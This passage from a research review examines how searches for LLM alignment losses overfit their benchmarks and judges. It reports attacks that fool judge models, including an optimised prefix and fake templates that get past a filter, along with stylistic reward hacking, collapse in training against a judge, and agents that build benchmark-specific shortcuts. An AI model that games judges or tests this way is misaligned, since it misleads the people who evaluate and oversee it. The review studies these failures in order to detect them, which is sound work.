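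Two defences failed. One was to keep the real template secret and publish only reworded versions. Zheng, Pang and colleagues optimised a prefix on reworded templates and still won 92.1 per cent of the time on the original, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The other was a filter that rejects improbable text. To let all of GPT-4 Turbo's answers through, the threshold had to be so high that the fake template passed too.

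A search over loss functions is very unlikely to find anything like this. A loss changes only how strongly training pushes on pairs of ordinary answers, which don't contain imitation templates. A trained model could plausibly start to boast, but boasting didn't work. Anyone who read a few of the winning answers would also see immediately that something was wrong.

The result is more worrying for methods in which a judge's verdicts directly shape the text. In reinforcement learning with a judge as the reward, a model can drift towards any text that scores well. Agents that write their own training data, as Anthropic's automated researchers did, also have more freedom than a loss function does. Testing on held-out prompts with the same judge would still have shown a win, because the prefix also worked on prompts not used in the random search.

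Arena-Hard has since changed its judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) notes that the benchmark's documentation now lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official set-up. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The maintainers may have had other reasons for the change. A new judge could make an old prefix useless until someone reruns the random search, but style control wouldn't stop a judge from misreading a fake template.

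### Style and substance

Ordinary candidates can also benefit from a judge's errors, by writing in a style that it overrates. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models with higher judge scores also do better on tests with right answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with about 152,000 questions in all, into SOS-Bench, which measures world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

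They report that judges' preferences didn't correlate with any of the three. The amount and variety of supervised fine-tuning data best predicted a good SOS-Bench result.

The missing correlation with world knowledge is the least surprising, because preference training mostly changes how a model answers and was unlikely to add many facts. Feuer and colleagues treat knowledge as a measure of honesty, reasoning that a model can't answer truthfully without the relevant facts. The missing correlations with safety and instruction following are more troubling, since people who publish new preference losses often claim to improve both.

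To see what the judges were rewarding, the researchers rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one. The table shows how closely each criterion's scores followed the overall score across models, averaged over four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
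| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than their instructions call for. However, the same judge gave all six verdicts, so favouring an answer for some other reason may have led it to give that answer high marks for style.

Their next experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers themselves. They took one high-scoring model's answers, made the same change to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge the result.

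| Change to every answer | Loss of score (%) |
|---|---|
| More repetitive wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96 |

Comparing sarcasm with error is not quite fair because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one fact. The researchers had also asked for an obnoxious tone, which most people would dislike. The compressed answers are better evidence. The model that compressed them had instructions to keep every factual claim, yet their scores fell almost five times as much as those of the answers with a wrong fact. A search guided by this judge would probably reject a loss function that made answers shorter and accept one that made them slightly less accurate.

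That may be how a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 in tests by Feuer and colleagues. They describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call this stylistic reward hacking.

They also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with fixed answers. With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at only 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM. So part of the disagreement between the judge and the tests comes from the difference between what people like and what the tests measure, and would remain even if the judge copied people perfectly.

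LMArena, which maintains Arena-Hard, has warned against treating the benchmark as a substitute for human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported a gain of up to 112 per cent from training on Chatbot Arena data. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment used Arena-Hard, which has no human labels, and so isn't representative of Chatbot Arena. The objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to any new loss function whose inventors cite a higher Arena-Hard score as evidence that people will prefer the answers of models trained with it.

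### More selection, worse answers

Developers met this problem with reward models, where it is called reward over-optimisation, before judge models became common. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used one as a proxy, selecting answers or training a language model to score well on it. The proxy score kept rising, but the large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose and then fell.

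The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n, which means generating n answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the true reward well:

true gain = d(a − bd)

d = √( log n − (n − 1)/n )

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant a reflects how informative the proxy is at first, and b reflects how quickly its errors come to dominate. The table uses the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.25. Its second row assumes that proxy scores follow a bell curve.

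| Answers generated | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy score of the winner, in standard deviations above average | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| True gain | 0.39 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The true gain peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers. Going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises the proxy score by half but lowers the true reward by a fifth.

Over-optimisation is worse than selection inflation, where trying more candidates still improves the expected winner. Over-optimisation makes the winner worse, because a proxy's errors tend to cluster among the answers it scores highest.

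A search over a hundred losses applies much less of this pressure than you might expect from the table. Best-of-n picks a separate winner for every prompt, so it can exploit a different error each time. A search over losses picks one trained model for all the prompts, and every candidate was trained on the same data. The search could still favour a habit that the judge overrates, but it is less likely to reach the point where further selection does harm.

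Training with a judge as the reward applies far more pressure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three versions of a reinforcement-learning recipe in which a judge model supplied the main reward. The developers tracked progress on a separate in-house arena. With the first version, the model's arena rating peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. With the second, the rating levelled off early, and with the third it rose throughout training.

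The results depended heavily on how the developers turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. When the judge scored answers one at a time, the scores for a group of answers bunched into about a quarter of the available range. When the developers used the strength of the judge's preference between two answers, the reward was often close to the maximum even if one answer was barely better than the other, or no better. Plain pairwise verdicts worked best. The developers also penalized length, because the judge preferred longer answers. The third method shows that a model can train against a judge without collapsing, but the developers needed a measure outside the reward to tell the three methods apart.

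### Win rates that rise while accuracy falls

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) trained models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters against several judges. It used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training, a judge marks which of two is better, and DPO trains on the pair. It then measured each model's win rate against its SFT model, according to the judge for that setting, and its general ability, using average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

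The warning signs were clearest with the weakest judge, built on DeBERTa, a small, older language model. On a task meant to make answers less harmful, trained models often reached win rates above 90 per cent, while some lost more than 10 points of accuracy. The researchers also include examples of collapsed output. With Skywork, a much stronger reward model, one model's win rates stayed around 50 to 60 per cent, and the trade-offs were generally milder.

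They mainly compared choosing training pairs at random with picking the most informative ones, which took about 20 times as long per training cycle. The choice made little difference to win rates, but for Gemma 2B it made a large difference to accuracy on the harmlessness task. The table gives the average change in accuracy, with the standard deviation over seeds in brackets. Beaver is a reward model specialised in safety.

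| Judge | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −12.35 (14.08) | −0.39 (0.84) |
| Beaver | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |

The standard deviations for random pairs are larger than the average losses because some seeds collapsed and others didn't. Someone who trained one model with each loss, as Lu and colleagues did in the DiscoPOP search, might see only a seed that survived or only one that collapsed. If they saw a collapsed seed and looked only at its win rate, they could rank it first.

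Stronger judges reduced the damage but did not remove the conflict between win rate and accuracy. With GPT-5 mini as the judge on the same task, random pairs consistently gave higher win rates, while chosen pairs gave better accuracy for every model. A small loss of accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for less harmful answers, but a win rate doesn't measure how large that loss is. Najafi and Fyshe found a similar conflict in ordinary DPO, where the checkpoint with the best win rate did not have the best accuracy.

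### Changing the judge

If a lead depends on one judge's preferences, it should shrink when another judge grades the same answers. Models that nobody selected for their score provide a baseline for how much a change of judge matters. Yorke took answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, to the 500 hard prompts in the second version of Arena-Hard. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 mini scored about 53 on a scale where 50 means the two are level. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.18 points, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 3.97.

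The small change with Gemini hid many individual disagreements. The outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on 38.3 per cent of prompts, compared with about 19 per cent when Yorke reran GPT-4.1 three months later, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. These disagreements matter little when comparing two models that are far apart. They matter more when the individual verdicts become training labels, as in online DPO.

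Changing a judge's instructions can affect scores as much as changing the judge. When Yorke had GPT-4.1 return a verdict without reasoning first, and dropped several other instructions, the score fell by 4.09 points. Rankings also varied when the set-up was unchanged: three standard runs put GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. The choice of judge or instructions could therefore explain a new loss's lead of three or four points over DPO.

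Some systems keep their lead when the judge changes. *Re2A* (2026) used GPT-5.2 both to build the training data for a system that recommends products in conversation and to grade its answers, which could easily have inflated its score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the same answers without being told which system wrote them. All three judges put the system ahead of a rival method, with 95 per cent intervals for the lead entirely above zero. The lead can't be due only to GPT-5.2's preference for its own style, though it could still reflect a preference that all three judges share.

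A much less reassuring result appeared in October 2026 in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a loss that adjusts DPO's β during training. In an appendix, Qu and colleagues retest nine models released with the original SimPO study: an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and eight versions trained further with different preference losses. Earlier Arena-Hard results for these losses came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI has since retired, so they used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The AlpacaEval column below comes from models they trained themselves with a similar recipe, so it is only a rough comparison.

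| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard, original prompts (%) | Arena-Hard, second version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.8 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 11.2 | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 19.7 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 19.2 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 19.5 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 8.6 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 6.4 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 16.9 | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC | 10.1 | 7.7 | 0.5 |

On both versions of Arena-Hard, every preference-trained model scored below the SFT model it started from. Chance can't explain this, because the 95 per cent intervals don't overlap even for the smallest gap on the original prompts, between SFT and CPO, and scores on the two versions have a rank correlation of 0.98.

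One explanation is that these losses taught the models a style that the old judge overrated and GPT-4.1 doesn't. The models had learned from preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, so they could well have picked up habits that judges of that generation scored highly. If so, this would be the clearest known case of preference losses inflating a judge's scores.

But a fault in the test could produce the same pattern. Qu and colleagues report which judge and benchmark version they used in the retest, but not which chat template, the set of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. A model given the wrong template may ramble or fail to stop, and preference training could make it more sensitive to the error. Any such fault would presumably affect both Arena-Hard columns, so their close agreement doesn't rule it out. A reversal across all eight losses would also be a much larger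 effect than Yorke saw from changing the judge, though Yorke's models had not been through this kind of training.

It is also unclear which judge graded the AlpacaEval results. Qu and colleagues say they used that benchmark's official settings, but its official judge is the same retired version of GPT-4 Turbo. Either they ran AlpacaEval before that version was retired, or they used a different judge.

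They conclude only that Arena-Hard scores from the old and new judges may not be comparable, and they leave Arena-Hard out of their main results. Their own loss beats DPO by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval with the same starting model. They report no Arena-Hard score for it, so it is unknown whether it would also fall below SFT there. A single appendix in a single preprint is weak evidence that preference training made the models worse. If the original study's answers still exist, grading them with GPT-4.1 would distinguish between the two explanations, because only the judge would have changed.

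## How can overfitting to the search benchmark be detected?

Researchers test a winning objective for overfitting by changing part of the setup that produced its score and checking whether it still beats the baseline. The table matches six such tests to the causes of failed transfer described earlier.

| Test | Likely cause if the lead disappears | What could still be wrong if the lead survives |
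|---|---|---|
| Train the winner and the baseline again with new seeds | A lucky training run | Luck with the questions, or any gain specific to the benchmark |
| Score both on new items from the same benchmark | Lucky questions, or adaptation to them | The gain may depend on the benchmark's format, topics or judge |
| Score both on a different benchmark for the same behaviour | A benchmark-specific gain | The two benchmarks may share a judge or a flaw |
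| Regrade the same answers with a judge from another model family, then with people | A flattered judge | Judges and people may share a taste for the wrong thing |
| Train with another model size, dataset or β | Dependence on the search's own setting | Settings that nobody tried |
| Read the method and its output, and disable anything suspicious | A leak, tampering or a shortcut | Tricks that the reader doesn't recognise |

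The winner's score will usually fall on new seeds and questions because selection inflated it, so a fall alone is not a sign of severe overfitting. A better measure is how much of the winner's lead over the baseline remains, which requires testing both with the same new seeds, questions and judge. If only the winner is retested, a harder set of questions will look like overfitting, and if the baseline's one training run was unlucky, the winner's lead will still be overstated.

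Retraining with new seeds and testing on new questions detect different kinds of luck. A loss that happens to suit the 80 questions in MT-Bench will probably suit them again when someone retrains the model with a new seed. New questions reveal this overfitting, but testing the same trained model on them can't show whether its training run was lucky.

One test on a different benchmark or model is rarely enough. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for a better harness, the set of prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. They then tried the result on six other benchmarks and six other base models. It helped on only some of the benchmarks, but it raised average success across the other models by 9.8 percentage points. If they had tested only one extra benchmark, the outcome would have depended on which one they picked.

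Inspection is easy when the search produces a formula. Plotting DiscoPOP and reading its code are enough to reveal its wrong slope at zero and its missing β. When the search produces training data, inspection means looking for examples that imitate the benchmark's format.

Researchers can first change the seeds, the benchmark, the judge and the base model together, which is quicker than changing one at a time to isolate the cause of a failure. If the lead survives, there is little left to diagnose. If it disappears, they can undo the changes one by one to find out which mattered.

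### How many prompts and seeds does a test need?

A lead can also disappear because the new test is too small to show it. Suppose two models have win rates of around 13 per cent, as the DiscoPOP models did against GPT-4, and the true difference between them is 2 points. If each model answers its own separate set of prompts, the number of prompts each one needs is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / δ²

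Here p is the win rate, δ is the difference, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting the difference). With p = 0.13 and δ = 0.02, n is about 4,400. A test with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would detect that difference only about 22 per cent of the time. The true difference would have to be 4.7 points for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. These figures treat each verdict as a win or a loss. AlpacaEval's judge returns probabilities, which vary less, so the number of prompts needed is somewhat lower.

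Giving both models the same prompts helps more, because a prompt that is hard for both no longer counts as a difference between them. Only prompts on which one model wins and the other loses add noise. If D is the share of such prompts, the requirement becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (D − δ²) / δ²

Two unrelated models with 13 per cent win rates would have different outcomes on about 23 per cent of prompts, so the comparison would again need 4,400 prompts. If they differ on 10 per cent, about 1,950 prompts are enough, and if they differ on 5 per cent, about 970. A paired comparison can therefore cut the number of prompts needed by more than half, but AlpacaEval's 805 would be enough to detect a 2-point difference only if the models differed on about 4 per cent of them.

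In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) illustrate how hard it is to separate close competitors even with much more data. They used paired tests to compare the leader on the public leaderboard of a Kaggle contest to predict photo quality with each of the next nine entries, using the 8,400 test cases that had played no part in that ranking. After a Bonferroni correction, only the eighth- and ninth-ranked entries differed significantly from the leader.

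Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the noise from training. If scores vary between runs of the same loss with a standard deviation of 1 point, training noise alone gives the difference between single runs of two losses a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Even with unlimited prompts, comparing one run of each loss would detect a true 2-point difference only 29 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance of detecting that difference with different numbers of prompts and seeds, assuming the models have different outcomes on 10 per cent of prompts.

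| Prompts, same for both losses | 1 seed per loss | 8 seeds per loss |
|---|---|---|
| 805 | 20% | 37% |
| 4,000 | 27% | 81% |

Researchers need both more prompts and more seeds. The calculation assumes that the two losses disagree on the same prompts for every seed. In practice, some disagreements would average out across seeds, which would help, but researchers must also estimate the training noise from a few runs, which reduces statistical power somewhat.

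The training noise in this example is not extreme. Lu and colleagues' two DPO checkpoints differed by 1.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval against GPT-4, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The number of seeds needed grows with the square of the noise, so researchers should measure the noise before choosing how many seeds to run.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

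A held-out set normally loses its value once its scores influence the search. Two algorithms from 2015 greatly slow this decline by limiting what each score reveals.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs Thresholdout. It needs two sets of questions. The researchers can use one freely, and the other (the holdout) stays behind the algorithm. They also choose a threshold, such as 3 points, and a budget. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

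1. It calculates the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than the threshold, plus a little random noise, it returns the score from the open set. The researchers learn only that the two scores are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

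If a candidate scored 15 per cent on the open set and 14 on the holdout, the search would get back 15. If it scored 19 and 14, the search would get back roughly 14 and use up one unit of the budget. Because of the noise, no single holdout question has much influence on the reported score, so a search can't gradually learn which answers score well on those questions.

The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the candidate's true average until candidates have overfitted the open set more times than the budget allows. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that few of them overfit. But the theorem requires far more questions than any chat benchmark has. For 100 candidates, a tolerance of 5 points, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one, it requires about 5.5 million. The algorithm may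 still help with a few thousand questions, but the guarantee no longer applies.

The Ladder works with a single set of questions and reports only the best score so far. For win rates, where higher is better, it works like this:

1. Set a step size, such as 1 point.
2. If a new candidate beats the current best by more than the step, round its score to the nearest step and report it as the new best.
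3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

If the best score so far is 13 per cent, a candidate that scores 13.6 is reported as 13, and one that scores 14.4 is reported as 14. Tiny gains don't change the reported score, so the search can't build up an advantage from many lucky ones.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with k candidates and n questions, the best score reported by the Ladder differs from the true best by at most a constant times (log k / n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with √(k/n). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 therefore multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by 10, but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.3. The Ladder's bound grows more slowly because the Ladder doesn't estimate the quality of candidates that fail to improve on the best.

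Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It accepts a candidate whose paired lead over the current best is more than one standard error, roughly a 15 per cent significance level. They describe this lenient rule as a heuristic. In a simulated attack that combined random guesses according to their scores, an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would explain. On 1,785 real entries from the photo contest, where there had been little overfitting, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's system.

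A simpler variant returns only one bit, indicating whether the candidate beat the current best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) shows that this gives usable confidence intervals if the researchers fix the maximum number of candidates and improvements in advance. With 5,000 questions, 50 candidates and up to 7 improvements, the first best score is accurate to within 2.4 points and the seventh to within 4.7, at 95 per cent confidence overall. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the same formula gives margins of 5.9 and 11.7 points, too wide to confirm most published leads. On eight machine-learning tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores.

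Parallel searches can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant uses. Nine agents with separate Ladders who share their findings are in the same position as a contestant with nine accounts, so they should share one Ladder.

Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder can detect a benchmark-specific gain. Both guarantee accuracy only relative to the average score over unlimited questions from the same source, graded in the same way. If a loss teaches a model to write numbered lists, and the judge overrates numbered lists, the model will score just as well on fresh questions from that source. Thresholdout's two scores would agree, and the Ladder would correctly report a new best score.

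### Can a fresh agent repeat the result from a short description?

Bertran and colleagues' main experiment, from June 2026, uses a different test for overfitting, based on how briefly a strategy can be described. A few words should be enough to describe a strategy that works in general, but not one that works only because it fits thousands of particular validation examples, since the description would have to contain too much information about those examples.

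The experiment used three agents, all based on Claude Opus. An explorer trained models and saw only their validation scores. Each time it reached a new best score, a compressor read its records and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A reproducer then trained its own model using that description and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code. One description of an image classifier listed little more than the number of channels in each layer, the optimiser, the learning rate and the batch size.

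The reproducer passed if its validation score was within 5 per cent of the explorer's. With either length of description, it passed at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had reached a new best. All three failures were in image classification. Reproducers with a blank description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on separate held-out data, so there was little overfitting to detect.

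To check that the test could fail, the researchers then tried to cause overfitting. They told explorers to maximise validation performance above all else and gave them the validation examples with their labels. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case from 5,000 images to 200, or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation examples. For 38 of the 102 new best results, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer in all 38, and in 6 of the other 64.

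| | Reproducer failed | Reproducer passed |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer had overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Explorer had not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

The detection rate was perfect, but the overfitting was crude. The agents had trained on the test set, and a reproducer without access to it could not copy them. Searches for alignment objectives usually have access only to scores, so their overfitting is likely to be milder, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would detect it.

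The 5 per cent tolerance is also too generous for small gains. One of the eight tasks was to train a reward model on people's preferences, and reproducers passed each of the four times the explorer set a new best. The explorer's first model had a log-loss of 0.672 on held-out data, only 3 per cent better than the 0.693 for a model that rates every pair as even. A reproducer whose model had learned nothing would therefore probably have passed at that point. On MT-Bench, 5 per cent of DPO's score is about 0.4, more than four times the lead over DPO of the best loss in the DiscoPOP search. A version of the test for alignment objectives should require the reproducer to recover most of the lead over the baseline, not most of the score.

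For a search over loss functions, the description is the formula and its settings, which are already short. The compression test then amounts to retraining with a new seed and new code. This would expose a lucky run or a detail left out of the description, but not a loss that scores well by exploiting the judge's stylistic preferences, because a strategy like "answer in confident numbered lists" can be described in a few tokens.

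### Held-out tests that share the benchmark's flaw

New questions can't expose a shortcut that works on them too. *Harness-Delta Attribution*, published in October 2026, looks for such shortcuts directly. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied searches in which an agent repeatedly edits a harness and keeps the version that scores highest on a set of search tasks. They split the winner's gain into three parts using two extra measurements:

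- overfitting = winner's score − winner's score with detected shortcuts disabled
- extra computation = score of the original harness given the winner's computing budget − original score
- remainder = winner's score with shortcuts disabled − score of the original harness given the winner's budget

The three parts sum to the total gain. An analysis agent looks for shortcuts in the code and prompts and removes each with the smallest possible edit. A person checks this step and how the agent matched the computing budgets.

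One harness search on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, raised the success rate of a small Qwen model by 27.1 points, which is 13 more of the 48 search tasks. The new harness contained a rule that warned the model whenever its fix was longer than the successful fixes in the search tasks. Disabling that rule lost 3 of the 13 tasks. The new harness also called the model 1.44 times as often, and giving the original harness one more attempt at each task gained 3 tasks. The remaining 7 came from other changes, such as telling the model when an edit had not changed any file.

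Ding and colleagues ran 25 searches, using three methods and four benchmarks, and 21 of them produced a significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain and extra computation for 14 per cent.

LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, shows how a held-out score can mislead. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern and told the model to favour the option, or selected it without consulting the model. The validation and test questions had the same flaw. With the new harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score of 60 per cent would have looked like successful transfer.

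The same problem appeared in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For the smallest model, the search produced a 503-line program of fixed rules that never called the language model. It solved every search task and 93.3 per cent of the held-out games, even though the researchers had kept some types of chore and some rooms out of the search. The simulated house followed the same rules in every game, so a program written for those rules could solve most of the held-out games too.

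Whether this is overfitting depends partly on the purpose. A list of places where mugs are usually found would be useful to a real household robot. But someone trying to improve a language model's planning learned nothing from a program that didn't use a language model.

In 16 searches with one of the methods, choosing the winner on a separate validation set raised the held-out score in 10 and lowered it in 6. In 14 of the 16, the gain on held-out tasks was still smaller than the gain on the search tasks.

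The analysis can remove only shortcuts that someone recognises, so it can understate the overfitting share. It also doesn't separate luck from the rest of the gain. Ding and colleagues tested each gain for significance on the same tasks used to select the winner, without correcting for having picked the best of many candidates. On SWE-bench, they attributed none of the gain to overfitting or extra computation for two models, yet both models did worse on held-out tasks than with the original harness. The gains were only 4 and 6 tasks out of the 48 used in the search, so chance is a plausible explanation.

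Searches for losses could use the same method. If a new loss makes a model write longer answers, researchers can use the baseline model, told to write equally long answers, as the control. If the winning answers contain more headings and lists, researchers can remove the formatting from both models' answers and have the judge compare them again.

### Adding tasks after the search

Adding tasks to the benchmark after the search ends can also expose overfitting. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, did this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents solve problems by typing commands into a computer. Three methods each improved the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks, and the researchers then tested the three resulting agents on those tasks plus 10 new ones. GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt, Meta Harness edits its code, and RELAI-VCL can change either but rejects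 any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. The last column below gives the results for all 22 tasks minus those for the original 12, counting two trials per task.

| Agent | 12 search tasks (%) | All 22 tasks (%) | 10 new tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5 | 56.8 | 10 of 20 trials |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 7 of 20 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 14 of 20 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 13 of 20 |

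GEPA improved on the search tasks but scored below the original agent on the full set. The drop was only one trial out of 44, and even the difference on the new tasks could easily be due to chance. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and much of the new text consisted of lessons named after particular search tasks.

The researchers work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL and describe its transfer as the strongest. It was the strongest on the full set, but that set includes the tasks used for optimisation. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness solved one more trial than RELAI-VCL. Studies with this design should report results on the new tasks separately, because mixing them with results on the old ones hides part of any overfitting.

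In a second phase, each method optimised on all 22 tasks, and GEPA's score rose to 72.7 per cent, matching RELAI-VCL's earlier result. GEPA's new score does not measure transfer, because the method had optimised on every task used to score it.

### A protocol for a search over 100 losses

The following plan is for a team that wants to know whether any of a hundred losses beats DPO by 2 points. It assumes training runs like those in the DiscoPOP search, which take about 4 GPU-hours each, and training noise of about 1 point.

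| Stage | Losses | New seeds per loss | Training runs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the noise | DPO | 10 | 10 | 1,000 search prompts |
| Search | 100 candidates | 1 | 100 | The same 1,000 |
| Choose a winner | 8 finalists and DPO | 4 | 36 | 2,000 new prompts |
| Final test | Winner and DPO | 8 | 16 | 4,000 prompts from another source |

This takes 162 runs, or about 650 GPU-hours, compared with 400 for the search alone.

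Before the search, the team writes down the main measure, the smallest lead worth having, the maximum number of candidates and the rule for declaring success. It then separates the three sets of prompts and removes near-duplicates between them. If an agent runs the search, it should have no access to the final prompts or any description of them, to avoid leaks like those in Gallego's experiments. The ten DPO runs show how much scores vary when only the seed changes. If this noise is 2 points instead of 1, the final test needs roughly four times as many seeds, or the team can detect only a larger lead.

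**Search and finalists.** The search can reuse its 1,000 prompts without limit, since nobody will rely on those scores later. Scoring on several different benchmarks, as Chen and colleagues did, makes it harder for a loss to win through a narrow trick. The eight best losses then go forward. Taking only the top one would waste much of the search, because a single noisy score is weak evidence of the order among the leaders. Four new seeds on new prompts give a much better ranking. If the finalists get extra tuning at this stage, DPO should get the same number of settings.

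Before the team chooses a loss, someone reads the formulas and a sample of the answers. Two finalists that are nearly the same function should count as one, and a loss that works at only one value of β should be dropped unless the team accepts a result that narrow.

For the final test, the team trains the winner and DPO again, because the winner was probably lucky in the runs that decided the choice. The prompts test the same behaviour but come from a source the search didn't use. Two judges, both from different model families than the judge in the search, grade every answer. At the price Li and colleagues gave for AlpacaEval, the 64,000 verdicts would cost about $800 per judge.

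People should also compare the two models' answers on some of the prompts. With 500 comparisons, the team has an 80 per cent chance of noticing if people prefer one model about 56 per cent of the time. This can expose a badly misled judge but can't confirm a small gain. The team can also use the human ratings to correct the judges, by the method described earlier. A few more runs with both losses on a model of a different size would show whether the same loss still does better there.

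The team looks at the final results once. A reasonable rule is to claim an improvement only if the 95 per cent interval for the lead over DPO is above zero with both judges. If the winner fails this test, the team can't try the next finalist on the same prompts and report that result as held-out. It must either use new prompts or report that the search found no clear improvement.

The most important number to publish is how many candidates the team tried, including those it abandoned and any settings it adjusted by hand. With that number and the noise from the DPO runs, a reader can estimate how much of the search score is due to luck.

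The paper should give the winning objective's search score next to its final score, and the final score for every seed. It should also list the tuning budget of each method, the exact version and instructions of each judge, and the chat template. Publishing the models' answers takes little effort and lets others grade them again when a judge is retired, as Arena-Hard's original judge was.
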